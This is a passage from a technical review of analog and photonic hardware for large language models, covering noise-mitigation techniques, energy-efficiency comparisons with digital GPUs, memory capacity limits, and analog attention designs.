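Wx = R_outᵀ (R_out W R_inᵀ) (R_in (x − μ)) + Wμ

Here μ is the average input, measured beforehand, and R_in and R_out are rotations, matrices that mix numbers without changing their overall size. The array stores the rotated weights in the first brackets. Digital logic subtracts μ from the input and rotates the difference, and the array multiplies it by the stored weights. Digital logic then rotates the result back and adds Wμ, which is known in advance.

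The rotations help because they spread out large values. For example, one rotation turns the weights 8, 0, 0, 0 into −4, 4, 4, 4, and applying it again restores the original numbers. This halves the largest weight, and so halves the errors that scale with it. Clipping has a similar effect but, unlike a rotation, it changes the model. Rotation also lowers the peaks in the sums, so a coarse ADC can cover them in smaller steps. Karfakis and Gupta keep each input rotation within one array, because mixing across arrays would spread a large value into all of the arrays' ADCs.

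The simulations covered phase-change memory and RRAM one day after programming, with 512 by 512 arrays. On RRAM with 6-bit ADCs, the largest model, Phi-4 (14 billion weights), fell from an average of 74.4% on four multiple-choice tests to 27.0%, and the rotations and centering brought it back to 72.2%. Models of one to two billion weights recovered less. The method adds less than 1% to the number of operations. In a reproduction of IBM's setting, the method came within 1.3 points of hardware-aware training on Phi-3-mini and within 2.7 on Llama-3.2-1B.

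This result also affects the energy estimates in the previous section, where Chen and colleagues used ADCs with 9 to 12 bits. Karfakis and Gupta's language models lost only another 3 points on average when the ADCs had 4 effective bits. If each bit doubles the energy of a conversion, going from 9 bits to 6 cuts that energy by a factor of eight. The simulation's figures are effective bits, so real converters would need somewhat more bits.

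### Keeping the sensitive parts digital

A chip can also compute the parts of the model most sensitive to noise digitally. This suits mixture-of-experts models, which split most of their weights into groups called experts and use only a few experts for each token. Chowdhury and colleagues tested OLMoE, with 7 billion weights, and DeepSeekMoE, with 16 billion. In a simulation with the IBM chip's programming noise, running OLMoE's attention weights (4% of the total) in analog hurt the model more than running its least sensitive experts (82%) in analog. Errors in the attention layers affect every token, because every token passes through them.

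Their method keeps all such shared parts digital, then ranks the experts by the size of their largest neurons, measured by the norm of each neuron's weight vector. They prove for a simplified model that experts specialising in frequent tokens develop larger neurons and are more vulnerable to noise. The digital OLMoE averages 63.2% on eight tests.

| Computed digitally | Score at normal noise | Score at 2.5 times the noise | Tokens per joule, relative to digital |
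|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61.1% | 49.7% | about 2,300 |
| Shared parts | 62.0% | 56.7% | 12 |
| Shared parts and an eighth of the experts | 62.4% | 58.6% | 5.9 |
| Shared parts and a quarter of the experts | 62.5% | 59.6% | 3.4 |

The last column gives Chowdhury and colleagues' estimates, not measurements. They suggest that moving 5% of the weights to digital hardware removes nearly all of the projected energy advantage. At normal noise, this raises accuracy by one percentage point.

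The KV cache needs different treatment because the chip writes new keys and values while it generates text. In *Selective KV Cache Protection*, Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that errors in the first and the most recent tokens do the most harm. Recent tokens carry the local context. The first token usually means little, but models learn to direct attention to it when nothing else is relevant, so an error there affects every later step. Their proposed system keeps the first 8 and the latest 120 tokens in digital memory and stores the rest in analog arrays.

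Feng and colleagues fitted their noise model to measurements of hundreds of chips and simulated nine language models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. Noise in the cache raised the average perplexity from 11.06 to 33.91, and protecting the 128 tokens reduced it to 11.95. Much of the unprotected average comes from the two smallest models. For the largest, Qwen3-32B, noise raised perplexity from 6.87 to 11.20, and protection reduced it to 7.38. In this noise model, warming the chip from 25 to 100°C quadruples the noise, which is a concern for data-centre hardware that runs hot.

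A fixed split between noisy and digital arithmetic doesn't account for some tokens being harder than others. *State-Dependent Hybrid Computing for Robust and Efficient LLaMA 3.2-1B Inference* (Adeseye, Adeseye and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule that chooses between the two for each operation while the model runs, switching to digital when the text is long, the model is uncertain or the inputs are large. With generic noise, perplexity was 18.4 for the digital model and 24.6 for the fully noisy one. A fixed split with 60% of operations on the noisy path gave 21.7, while the flexible rule gave 19.9 with 67% of operations on that path. The noisy model got worse as the text grew longer, which is consistent with errors building up.

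### Diffusion models on a flash cluster

A model can also generate text in a way that is less sensitive to early mistakes. A diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over many rounds, starting with the tokens it predicts most confidently and leaving uncertain ones blank until it has more context.

Feng, Ye and colleagues tested whether this explains the robustness they observed. Drawing new noise in every round worked no better than keeping the same errors throughout, which suggests that the robustness doesn't come from averaging out noise over repeated rounds. But when they made a 45-million-weight model commit to a token in round 8 instead of round 0, the mismatches that followed dropped from 84% to 27%.

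They then used a cluster of 16 flash chips to do the multiplications in the attention and feed-forward layers, and did the rest digitally. These are partly hardware results, since the complete models never ran on the chips. The weights had an effective error of about 15%. The table gives GSM8K scores for two models with 8 billion weights, the autoregressive Llama-3 and the diffusion model LLaDA.

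| Model | Digital | With the flash chips |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 74.8% | 51.2% |
| LLaDA, 64 rounds | 38.1% | 22.7% |
| LLaDA, 256 rounds | 70.2% | 62.8% |
| LLaDA, 512 rounds | 74.1% | 71.2% |

Going from 64 rounds to 512 takes nearly eight times the energy, so part of the robustness comes from extra computation. Even with 512 rounds, LLaDA on the chips doesn't match Llama-3 on digital hardware.

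The claim that diffusion models tolerate 1.4 to 3 times as much weight noise is based on the noise level at which each model gets 2% worse. The ratio is 1.4 for models with 45 million weights, about 2 at 125 million and 3 at 8 billion. In the largest pair, Llama-3 gets 2% worse at 3% noise and LLaDA at 9%. The cluster that Feng and colleagues used is noisier than either level, so both models get more than 2% worse on it.

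### Is noise a software problem?

One reason for optimism is that the methods have improved quickly. In simulation, a 14-billion-weight model now comes within about two points of its digital score, without any retraining and with simple arrays. Digital designers developed rotations and LoRA for their own purposes, so analog chip developers benefit from research they didn't have to fund. Larger models also seem to tolerate noise better. In tests of the rotation method and in the KV cache study, the smallest models had the biggest losses. If that pattern continues, frontier models could be easier to run on analog hardware than any model tested so far.

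That is a long extrapolation, because some language models have trillions of weights. The largest model in these tests, used in the KV cache study, has 32 billion, and the next largest have 16 and 14 billion. Only the flash study used analog chips for models of a billion weights or more, and its 8-billion-weight Llama lost almost a third of its GSM8K score.

The choice of tests matters at least as much as model size. The best results come from multiple-choice questions, where the model only has to rank a few options. Perplexity tests also hide the problem described at the start of this section, because they give the model the correct text up to each token, so its own mistakes never enter the input. Losses are larger when models have to write out their reasoning. Phi-3-mini with hardware-aware training lost 9 points, and Llama 3.1 8B with LoRA scored 14 points below its digital counterpart.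 GSM8K problems take only a few steps to solve, whereas reasoning models and agents write far longer texts, and none of these studies tested answers of tens of thousands of tokens.

Noise at the level of IBM's chip seems manageable in software when answers are short. It is unclear whether this holds for long answers, but the available results suggest it does not. Small losses of accuracy also matter, because an operator who can accept losing a few points could instead save energy by running a smaller digital model.

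## Energy efficiency of complete systems against digital chips

Even if software can keep a model accurate on noisy hardware, an analog chip is only worth using if the complete machine needs less energy than a digital one. Published efficiency figures are a poor guide to this because they range from less than 1 to more than 8,000 TOPS/W, and most of the spread comes from what people count rather than how efficient the hardware is.

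### Why published figures differ so much

Precision accounts for the largest differences. The efficiency of the array behind the 8,000 figure, discussed in *IMC-CLINIC*, falls to 127.5 TOPS/W after conversion from 1-bit to 8-bit operations. Researchers also count bits in more than one way. Many count how many steps, each as wide as the typical noise, fit into the range of the signal. Morison, Al-Kayed and colleagues (2026), in *On the scaling limits of hypermultiplexed photonic tensor cores*, object that steps this narrow would be misread about 60% of the time. Effective bits, which are calculated by comparing the noise with rounding error, come out 1.79 lower for the same signal. An optical processor that Pappas and colleagues reported at 3.5 bits therefore has 1.7 effective bits.

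Peak speeds assume that the whole processor is busy. Pappas and colleagues' processor has a published speed of 262 trillion operations per second, which assumes that all its light paths work at once. In the experiments, the researchers ran one weight modulator and one input modulator at a time, switching them from path to path. Ratings for digital chips also depend on assumptions. Nvidia often advertises rates that assume half the weights are zero, which doubles the figure.

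Power figures also differ in which parts of the machine they cover. Zhu and colleagues plotted published photonic designs against GPUs and found that even similar designs could be far apart on the plot. They attribute this partly to inconsistent treatment of lasers, converters and the circuits that hold optical components at their settings. For example, Lightmatter gives its processor's power as 78 watts of electricity and 1.6 watts of light. A laser that turns 10% of its electricity into light would draw 16 watts to produce that light, so the total depends on whether the 78 watts include the laser's supply.

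The table compares systems that differ in these ways. Its digital ratings and modelled photonic core come from Morison and colleagues, and its EN100 figure comes from Peddie (2026), *EnCharge brings analog compute to M.2*.

| System | TOPS/W | Precision | What the power covers | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacitor array, 28 nm | 127.5 | 8-bit equivalent of a 1-bit figure | Multiplying circuit only | Published chip, converted |
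| EnCharge EN100 | 24 | Not stated | Whole card | Company's rating |
| IBM phase-change chip, accurate mode | 2.5 | Weights worth 3 to 4 bits | Arrays, pulse generators and ADCs | Measured |
| The same chip on one layer of an image classifier | 0.6 | Weights worth 3 to 4 bits | Digital processing and communication as well | Measured |
| Lightmatter's photonic processor | 0.8 | 16-bit, shared scales | Processor and the light it receives | Measured |
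| Photonic core, best designs | 3.9, 2.5, 1.4 | 2, 3, 4 effective bits | Lasers, optics, amplifiers and converters, but no memory | Modelled |
| IBM NorthPole (digital) | 6.1 | 4-bit integers | Whole board | Measured power |
| Nvidia H100 | 2.8 | 8-bit integers | Whole package with memory | Rated |
| Nvidia B200 | 4.5 | 8-bit integers | Whole package with memory | Rated |
| Nvidia B300 | 12.3 | 4-bit floating point | Whole package with memory | Rated |

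The two measured analog systems are less efficient than any of the digital chips. Both are research machines, and IBM's uses an older manufacturing process, but they are the only analog entries in the table for which anyone has run neural networks and reported the power.

### The EN100: 150 TOPS/W becomes 24

EnCharge AI has announced the EN100, a small accelerator card, but has published no benchmarks or shipment figures. Naveen Verma, its chief executive, cites about 150 trillion operations per second per watt (TOPS/W) for matrix multiplication in published chips, which he calls 15 to 30 times better than digital. The EN100 delivers 200 TOPS at about 8.25 watts, or 24 TOPS/W.

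An efficiency of 150 TOPS/W equals 0.0067 pJ per operation, and 24 TOPS/W equals 0.041 pJ. If the card's arrays reach Verma's figure, they use only about 16% of its power, and the rest goes to memory, data movement and control. Doubling the arrays' efficiency would then reduce the card's power by only 8%.

EnCharge doesn't say which number format the 200 trillion operations use. The card's efficiency is more than five times the B200's rating if they are 8-bit operations, but only twice the B300's if they are 4-bit. Either would be a real advantage, especially since, according to a press account Peddie mentions, the chip uses a 16-nanometre process, several generations behind Nvidia's.

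The advantage disappears when a language model generates text for one user. The card has 32 gigabytes of memory and reads it at up to 68 gigabytes per second. For a model with 7 billion 8-bit weights, it has to read 7 gigabytes per token, so Peddie calculates a limit of roughly 10 tokens per second. At that rate the arrays perform 0.14 trillion operations per second, less than 0.1% of their rated speed. The larger card combines four chips and would run a 4-bit model with 70 billion weights at no more than about 8 tokens per second.

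The card's memory supplies about 8 gigabytes per second per watt of the card's rated power. The B200's memory supplies about the same, with up to 8 terabytes per second at 1,000 watts. The two are therefore about equally efficient at full power for work whose speed depends only on memory bandwidth, regardless of how efficient their multipliers are.

In this case, replacing the analog arrays with the older digital multiplier in *IMC-CLINIC*'s comparison would increase the total energy per token by only about 1%, because reading memory uses most of the energy. Karfakis and colleagues assume 5 pJ per bit for LPDDR5X, a low-power memory of the general type the EN100 uses. At that rate, reading 7 gigabytes takes 0.28 joules. The token's 14 billion operations take about 0.0001 joules at 150 TOPS/W and 0.003 joules on the digital multiplier.

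Batching can help keep the EN100's arrays busy, but the card would have to use each 8-bit weight for about 1,500 tokens at a time, compared with about 240 for the B200. A long prompt can supply that many tokens, so the card suits prompt processing much better than generation.

### What limits a photonic core

Morison and colleagues provide the most detailed account of what a photonic core could achieve with present components. Their model covers a design that uses many colours, many paths and very fast modulators at once. With N colours, it works as follows:

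1. N modulators each write one row of the weight matrix onto light of all N colours, one number after another.
2. A passive router rearranges the colours so that each of its N outputs carries all N rows, each in a different colour.
3. Splitters make S copies of each output. A modulator on each copy dims all its colours together, which multiplies every row's current weight by one number from an input list.
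4. Filters separate the colours, and a detector for each colour adds up the products over time.

With N colours and S copies, the core performs N² × S MACs per time step using N + S × N modulators. At 35 colours, two copies and 25 billion steps per second, it performs 122 trillion operations per second with 105 modulators.

The copying also divides the light. Even without that division, the components lose 17 to 23 decibels, so at most 2% of the light gets through. Amplifiers have to make up for this, but each one adds noise and has a limited light output, which all the colours share. Morison and colleagues calculated this noise together with shot noise, laser noise, receiver noise and leakage between neighbouring colours. They also added up the power used by every component in the core. Then, for each level of precision, they searched by computer for the combination of colours, copies, speed,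 laser power and amplifiers that used the least energy per operation.

The table gives the best designs they found, which combine lithium niobate modulators with quantum-dot amplifiers.

| Effective bits | Colours | Copies | Billion steps per second | Trillion operations per second | Watts | TOPS/W | Amplifiers' share of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 | 8 | 34 | 551 | 141 | 3.9 | 21% |
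| 3 | 30 | 4 | 34 | 242 | 95 | 2.5 | 29% |
| 4 | 35 | 2 | 25 | 122 | 85 | 1.4 | 38% |
| 5 | 48 | 2 | 16 | 148 | 191 | 0.77 | 57% |
| 6 | 45 | 2 | 4.9 | 40 | 165 | 0.24 | 69% |

At 8 effective bits, the photonic core's efficiency drops to 0.025 TOPS/W. It matches 8-bit GPUs only when it computes with 2 effective bits. At 4 bits, the B300 is 8.5 times as efficient. The B300 is also much faster, reaching 13,500 trillion operations per second at about 1.1 kilowatts, while the photonic design reaches about 950 trillion with a 1-kilowatt limit.

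The comparison favors photonics because its power figure leaves out memory, the connection to the host computer, system cooling and calibration, while Nvidia's rating covers the whole package with its memory. The precisions also differ slightly. Multiplying 4-bit digital values gives an error equivalent to about 4.3 effective bits for evenly distributed numbers, and closer to 5 for the distributions typical of neural networks. This conversion is only approximate for the B300, because its 4-bit format is floating-point and its values are unevenly spaced.

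Better amplifiers would help, but not enough to match the B300. Doubling their maximum light output raises efficiency by 16 to 39%. Halving their power consumption raises it by about 10% in the 2-bit design and about 50% in the 6-bit design. If the amplifiers in the 4-bit design used no power, it would reach about 2.3 TOPS/W, still less than a fifth of the B300's figure. A new search with such amplifiers might find a better design, though. Low losses between chips matter at least as much as better amplifiers, and the main results already assume them. With each chip packaged and connected separately, the 4-bit design reaches 0.89 TOPS/W.

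More colours don't improve efficiency much either. Between 2 and 4 bits, every number of colours from about 9 to 64 gives an efficiency within 20% of the best. This contradicts a common argument for photonics, that light's enormous bandwidth allows almost unlimited parallelism. Extra colours make the core faster, but each needs its own receivers and a share of the amplifiers' output.

It is less certain how far the result applies to other designs. In this architecture one beam carries both numbers, and only about a ninth of the signal power carries the useful product. Designs that combine two beams, such as the Lightening-Transformer, avoid that loss. Morison and colleagues also assume short sums, with as many products as there are colours. Longer sums would reduce the ADCs' power, but ADCs, DACs and receivers together use at most 56% of the total in the 2- to 4-bit designs, so efficiency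 would improve by less than a factor of 2.3. The model doesn't describe the processors from Lightmatter and Lightelligence, which use neither several colours nor optical amplifiers for their computation. But Lightmatter's measured 0.8 TOPS/W gives no reason to think that leaving out these features solves the efficiency problem.

### A more favourable simulation

Zhu and colleagues, at the University of Texas at Austin and Arizona State University, got a much more optimistic result. They simulated three kinds of photonic processor under the same conditions, with eight 8 by 8 cores, 12 colours of light, 8-bit numbers and 5 billion steps per second. Unlike Morison and colleagues, they included memory. The processors ran two tasks of 2.1 million MACs each. The first was a step of attention, which multiplies four lists of 512 numbers by a freshly computed 512 by 1,024 matrix. The second was an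 ordinary layer of the same size with fixed weights.

The Lightening-Transformer was more energy-efficient than the B200, even though DACs and modulators used the largest share of its energy. In the interferometer mesh and the microring bank, converters, data movement and control offset much of the benefit. The mesh also could not run attention.

There are several reasons to prefer the more pessimistic estimate. The formula Zhu and colleagues use for laser power includes losses and precision but not laser noise or leakage between colours. They also assume 8-bit precision, although Tomich and colleagues put the practical limit at about 6 effective bits. The matrix in both tasks fits into half a megabyte, so neither task tests what happens when a model's weights exceed the chip's memory. Finally, Zhu led the design of the Lightening-Transformer. The simulation does show that the choice of architecture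 matters a great deal, and that results for one photonic design may not apply to another.

Tomich and colleagues simulated prompt processing split between a GPU and a photonic unit. Moving the matrix multiplications to the photonic unit saved up to 50% of the energy but no time. They assumed a very efficient GPU, at 0.07 pJ per MAC, which lowers the estimated saving from photonics. For external memory they assumed 1 pJ per bit, compared with the 13.1 pJ that Karfakis and colleagues give for the A100's HBM. They left out noise, drift and calibration.

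### Digital chips as a moving target

A new kind of chip has to beat the digital chips on sale when it arrives. Nvidia rates the H100, from 2022, at 2.8 TOPS/W for 8-bit numbers and the B200, from 2024, at 4.5, an improvement of about 26% a year. Lower precision adds to this. The 4-bit rating of the B300, from 2025, is more than four times the H100's 8-bit rating, an improvement of 63% a year. These rates are rough estimates from two or three chips. The gain from lower precision can't continue for long, because models lose accuracy below 4 bits.

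At 26% growth a year, digital efficiency triples in about five years. GPUs would match the EN100 around 2031 if its rating is for 8-bit numbers, or around 2028 if it is for 4-bit numbers. If its components didn't improve, the photonic 4-bit design would go from 8.5 times behind to about 27 times behind in those five years.

GPUs come close to their rated efficiency on large matrix multiplications. The B200's measured 8-bit speed corresponds to 3.9 TOPS/W, compared with a rating of 4.5. *Joule is FLOP* (2026) reports that well-tuned programs keep the active matrix units busy about 95% of the time and routinely reach the B200's power limit of about 1,000 watts. At that limit, the time a job takes is its total energy divided by the power limit. Saving energy therefore also makes a GPU faster, which gives Nvidia and its customers a strong reason to keep looking for savings.

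Designers of digital chips can also borrow the main idea of in-memory computing. IBM's NorthPole, which keeps its weights in memory beside digital multipliers, reaches about 6 TOPS/W with 4-bit numbers and 12 TOPS/W with 2-bit numbers. The 2-bit figure is about three times that of the best photonic design.

### How much cheaper arithmetic can save

Suppose matrix arithmetic uses a share f of a system's energy, and new hardware makes that arithmetic s times as efficient without changing anything else. The whole system then becomes more efficient by a factor of

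gain = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If arithmetic accounts for half of a digital system's energy use (f = 50%), cutting the energy for arithmetic by a factor of 25 (s = 25) makes the whole system 1.9 times as efficient. Even if the arithmetic took no energy, the gain would only be a factor of 2. Once s is large, f therefore matters more than s, and f depends heavily on what the chip is doing.

*From Tokens to Watt-hours* (Vartziotis, Kosteli and colleagues, 2026) gives the H100's energy use during token generation as 0.52 pJ per 16-bit operation and 11.68 pJ per bit read from HBM. At those rates, reading a 16-bit weight takes 187 pJ, and the multiplication and addition that use it for one user's token take 1.04 pJ. Arithmetic accounts for 0.6% of this energy with one user and 26% with 64 users sharing each read. These shares are upper limits because they leave out the KV cache, data movement within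 the chip and static power, which a chip draws even when idle.

Attention over a long text is similar. *AMMA* (2026) describes measurements of an H100 running the attention part of Qwen3-235B, a large language model, for a single user. The chip drew 693 watts while using only 5% of its computing capacity. Static power took 125 watts and HBM less than 200. The remaining 370 watts or so went mainly to the on-chip network, the cache and control logic. At 0.52 pJ per operation, arithmetic at 5% of the H100's peak 16-bit speed would take about 26 watts, or 4% of the total.

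Large matrix multiplications, which dominate training and prompt processing, use a far larger share of their energy for arithmetic. Suppose an A100 computes the result in tiles of 128 by 128 and feeds its matrix units from shared memory in pieces of 64 by 64. Each MAC then needs 2/128 of a number from the L2 cache and 2/64 of a number from shared memory. With the energy figures that Karfakis and colleagues use, these reads take 1.2 and 0.8 pJ and the MAC itself takes 1.4 pJ, so arithmetic's share is about 40%. The H100 gives a higher limit of 74%, since arithmetic would take 515 watts if the chip could sustain its peak 16-bit speed of about 990 trillion operations per second within its 700 watts.

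| Task | Arithmetic's share of energy (f) | Gain if arithmetic is 25 times as efficient | Gain if arithmetic is free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token generation, one user | at most 0.6% | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| Long-text attention, one user | about 4% | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| Token generation, 64 users | at most 26% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Large matrix multiplications, A100 example | about 40% | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Large matrix multiplications, H100 at its peak | at most 74% | 3.4 | 3.8 |

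So a 25-fold advantage in the multiplying circuit, like the one *IMC-CLINIC* calculates, becomes an overall gain of between 1.01-fold and 3.4-fold. Lightmatter concedes that even if arithmetic used almost no energy, "overall efficiency would still be constrained by data-transfer overhead". Lightmatter sells optical links for moving data, so it has a reason to stress this, but the GPU figures support the claim.

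The gain for a whole data centre would be smaller still, because servers also contain processors, network equipment and fans. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026), a study of coding agents and other workloads on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, concludes that the GPUs' own power readings don't fully account for the energy the whole system uses.

On the other hand, the formula assumes that operators use the new hardware the same way as the old. Karfakis and colleagues modelled 144 GPUs generating text with DeepSeek-V3, a large mixture-of-experts model, with a minimum speed guaranteed to each user. Doubling the speed of matrix arithmetic saved at most 6% of the energy per token if nothing else changed. When the operator could also change the batch size and how the model was divided between GPUs, the saving rose to 31%. Faster arithmetic left time for larger batches, which spread the energy for reading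 weights over more users. An analog chip would have to be faster as well as more efficient to allow the same change.

*IMC-CLINIC* argues that arithmetic's share of energy use is growing because agents take in long inputs over many turns, operators batch more conversations together, and speculative decoding checks several candidate tokens in one pass. The paper also cites a study of a cloud accelerator in which arithmetic used most of the energy after designers had cut data movement. These trends would raise the maximum energy saving from analog hardware, although digital chips also become more efficient when they use each weight more often.

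An array that holds its weights permanently also saves the energy of reading them, so f has to include that energy. In Long and colleagues' simulation of a 70-billion-weight model with 56 conversations, weights made up about half of the data read. By the H100's energy figures, arithmetic accounts for 13% of the energy in that case, and eliminating that energy would give a gain of less than 1.2. Arithmetic and weight reading together account for 57%, which raises the maximum gain to 2.3. Reaching that gain would take arrays large enough to hold all 70 billion weights.

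## Memory capacity, attention and training at frontier scale

Even 70 billion weights are far more than current analog chips can hold. According to the news site RRAM-Info, TetraMem's MLX300 holds up to 64 million 4-bit weights, so small models need no external DRAM. A model with a trillion weights would fill about 15,600 of these chips. Stored as 4-bit numbers, the same weights take up 500 gigabytes and fit in the memory of three B200s, which have about 180 gigabytes each.

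### A trillion weights on other designs

| Design | Weights per chip | Chips for a trillion weights |
|---|---|---|
| IBM HERMES (phase-change) | 4.2 million | 238,000 |
| TetraMem MLX300 (RRAM) | 64 million | 15,600 |
| Flash chip of 2022 | 80 million | 12,500 |
| 3D-NAND-CIM (stacked flash) | 3.8 billion, if the chip measures 800 mm² | 260 |

The last row is for 3D NAND flash, the memory used in solid-state drives, which stacks cells in many layers. *3D-NAND-CIM* (2026), a project supported by DARPA, IBM and Micron, reports 4.8 million weights per square millimetre, about 11 times the density of the 2022 flash chip. That density is for a macro, a block of memory with its own circuits. A complete chip also needs digital logic and an on-chip network, so the real number of chips would be higher than 260.

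Chip counts somewhat overstate the GPU's advantage, because an operator needs more than three B200s to serve many users and hold their KV caches. But a machine that stores the whole model in its arrays has hardware to multiply by every weight, and a single user can't keep it all busy. Suppose a model has 80 layers, each with four matrix multiplications in a row, and each multiplication takes 520 nanoseconds, as in HERMES's accurate mode. Ignoring attention and communication, a token would pass through in 0.17 milliseconds. One user could receive about 6,000 tokens per second, but each array would work only 1/320 of the time, so it would take 320 simultaneous conversations to keep them all busy.

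Phase-change arrays are too slow to rewrite for loading weights in turns to be a practical way around their limited capacity. According to *Deep Neural Network Inference with Analog In-Memory Computing* (Le Gallo, 2025), each HERMES core has 32 circuits for programming its 65,536 cells. If it writes 32 cells at a time, and each batch takes up to 30 rounds of nearly a microsecond, refilling the core can take about 60 milliseconds. The core would then have to multiply more than 100,000 inputs by the new weights for computing to take as long as writing. SRAM arrays can be rewritten much faster, but the new weights have to come from external memory.

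### Stacked memory for mixture-of-experts models

IBM's answer is to stack analog arrays in tiers. In *Efficient scaling of large language models with mixture of experts*, Büchel, Vasilopoulos and colleagues (2025) simulated large models on an abstract system of this kind. They assumed that all weights stay in non-volatile memory and that the tiers of a stack share converters, so only one tier can compute at a time.

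This restriction slows down an ordinary dense model, which uses every weight for every token. The tiers have to run in turn, so taller stacks mean longer waits. A mixture-of-experts model activates only a few experts per token, so if each expert has its own tier, most tiers can stay idle without causing delays. In the simulations, adding experts therefore made the model larger with little effect on the time per token.

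Le Gallo reports estimates of up to 20 times the throughput per unit of chip area and up to 1,000 times the energy efficiency of Nvidia's A100. With hardware-aware training and noise like that of HERMES, a mixture-of-experts model stayed within 1% of its software baseline on WikiText-103, a test of predicting Wikipedia text. Perplexity tests like this one don't show how errors build up in long answers.

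Measured figures for existing hardware suggest a smaller energy advantage. An A100 uses about 211 pJ to fetch a 16-bit weight and multiply it for one user. HERMES used about 3.3 pJ per MAC on a layer of its image classifier, including digital processing and communication. The A100 therefore uses 64 times as much energy per MAC, or 1.4 times as much if 64 users share each fetch. A GPU with 4-bit weights would also need less energy per fetch. However, HERMES uses a 14-nanometre process, and a newer chip should be more efficient.

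Mixture-of-experts models preserve more of analog memory's advantage because they make batching less effective. DeepSeek-V3 sends each token to 8 of the 256 specialised experts in a layer. With 64 tokens in a batch, each expert receives two on average, so a GPU fetches the expert's weights and uses them only twice. On the same figures, the ratio is then 32. This is the strongest case for analog memory in a data centre, and most large open models are now built this way.

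Stacking doesn't solve every problem. Shared converters save area, but each multiplication still needs its conversions, and Le Gallo reports that the converters and digital units on HERMES use more than 75% of its power. *Tile efficiency is not system efficiency*, an IBM Research talk abstract, lists keeping all the weights in place as an open issue, particularly for mixture-of-experts models.

### Photonic processors have to stream their weights

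Lightmatter's processor holds 65,536 weights at a time, so holding a trillion would take about 15 million processors. McMahon's passive optical surfaces would need about 10 square metres to hold a trillion weights, and those weights couldn't be updated. Photonic processors therefore have to stream weights from electronic memory, a step that already uses most of the energy when a GPU generates text for a few users.

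Lightmatter's processor performs about 500 million steps per second. If every step used new 8-bit weights, it would need 33 terabytes of weights per second, about four times what the B200's memory can deliver. With that memory, the processor would have to use each weight for at least four inputs to run at full speed. Even then, supplying 8 terabytes per second would take about 440 watts at the H200's 55 pJ per byte, more than five times what the processor itself uses.

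The energy saving depends on how many inputs use each weight before the chip replaces it. The table compares a hypothetical optical multiplier that uses no energy with the B200, which uses at most 0.52 pJ per 8-bit MAC, so it gives the most that optics could save on reading and multiplying weights.

| Inputs per weight | Energy to read the weight, per MAC | Maximum saving from optics |
|---|---|---|
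| 1 | 55 pJ | 1% |
| 8 | 6.9 pJ | 7% |
| 64 | 0.86 pJ | 38% |
| 256 | 0.21 pJ | 71% |
| 1,024 | 0.05 pJ | 91% |

Prompt processing and training easily reach the bottom row, since thousands of tokens pass through each layer together, but token generation usually doesn't. With DeepSeek-V3's pattern of experts, even a batch of 256 conversations gives each expert only eight tokens, which limits the saving on its weights to 7%. The trend towards mixture-of-experts models therefore helps stacked analog memory and hurts photonics.

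### Why attention needs fast writing

Attention is difficult for arrays with fixed weights because its key and value matrices are computed from the input text. For each new token, the model multiplies a new query vector by the stored keys and uses the resulting scores to form a weighted sum of the values.

Each step adds only one key and one value per attention head, so an array could in principle hold the KV cache and add to it. But frequent writes can wear out the cells. If an array stores the latest 1,024 tokens and the model generates 1,000 tokens per second, the array overwrites each cell about once a second. With up to 30 pulses per write, a phase-change cell that survives 100,000 pulses would last about an hour, and one that survives 100 million would last about 39 days.

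Interferometer meshes don't suit attention either, because, as Zhu and colleagues pointed out, software would have to decompose the matrix again for every token.

One proposal is to use different memories for different parts of the model. In *ThAME*, Dhingra, Pal and colleagues (2026) combine ferroelectric memory chiplets, which keep their state without power, with DRAM chiplets to suit the different needs of experts and attention. They report up to 15.7 times the speed and 9.8 times the energy efficiency of earlier accelerators for mixture-of-experts models.

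### Gain cells for the KV cache

In *Analog in-memory computing attention mechanism for fast and energy-efficient large language models*, Leroux, Manea and colleagues (2025) store the cache in gain cells. A gain cell keeps a number as the voltage on a capacitor, as DRAM does, but a separate transistor turns this voltage into a current. Reading doesn't disturb the stored value, so an array can read all its cells at once. Writing takes 10 nanoseconds and causes little wear.

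Two arrays handle each attention head:

1. DACs write the newest key and value over the oldest ones, using 8 voltage levels. The arrays keep the latest 1,024 tokens.
2. The query enters the first array as voltage pulses with 16 possible lengths of up to 15 nanoseconds. Each column collects charge in proportion to the match between the query and one stored key.
3. A circuit at each column turns the charge into a new pulse. Negative scores produce no pulse, and very high scores all produce the maximum length.
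4. These pulses enter the second array, which holds the values and forms the weighted sum.
5. Counters measure the final pulses and convert the result to one of 32 levels.

The scores stay analog, so the design needs no ADC between the two multiplications. The circuit in the third step also replaces softmax, the function that normally makes the weights of all tokens add up to one. To compute softmax, every column would need the scores of all the others.

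Because of these changes, an existing model can't simply be copied onto the new hardware. Copying a partly adapted version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, onto the simulated cells raised its perplexity to 1,757. Rescaling the inputs and outputs of each layer brought it down to 21, and further training improved the model again. The final version averaged 41.8% on six language tests, compared with 43.0% for the public GPT-2 and 41.5% for a digital version that Leroux and colleagues trained themselves. With 1.5 billion weights, the adapted model averaged 51.7%, the public GPT-2 55.1% and the digital version 50.2%.

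In circuit simulations, computing attention for one token in one head takes 65 nanoseconds and 6.1 nanojoules. Digital control and routing account for about two thirds of this energy. Leroux and colleagues estimate that, for attention alone, the design is 100 times as fast as an H100 and uses 1/70,000 as much energy.

Most of the energy ratio comes from running a small job on a large GPU. The 12 heads of one GPT-2 layer would use 73 nanojoules on gain cells, so the ratio implies about 5 millijoules on the H100. Their cache contains only 3.1 megabytes of 16-bit numbers, which the H100 can read for about 0.3 millijoules at 11.68 pJ per bit. Counting only the energy for this read, the H100 uses about 4,000 times as much as gain cells, or about 750 times as much if it also stores its cache as 3-bit numbers. That advantage is still very large, and batching doesn't reduce it because each conversation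 has its own cache.

Storage is a harder problem because the silicon cells lose charge with a time constant of 5 milliseconds. Leroux and colleagues assume that each layer takes only the 65 nanoseconds needed for attention, so a GPT-2 token takes 0.8 microseconds and a cell loses 15% of its value over the whole window. But at 100 tokens per second, tokens are 10 milliseconds apart, and a cell loses 86% of its value before the next one. Leroux and colleagues point to gain cells with oxide transistors, which hold their values for several seconds. That is long enough for a few hundred tokens at the same speed, so longer texts would need regular rewriting of the cells.

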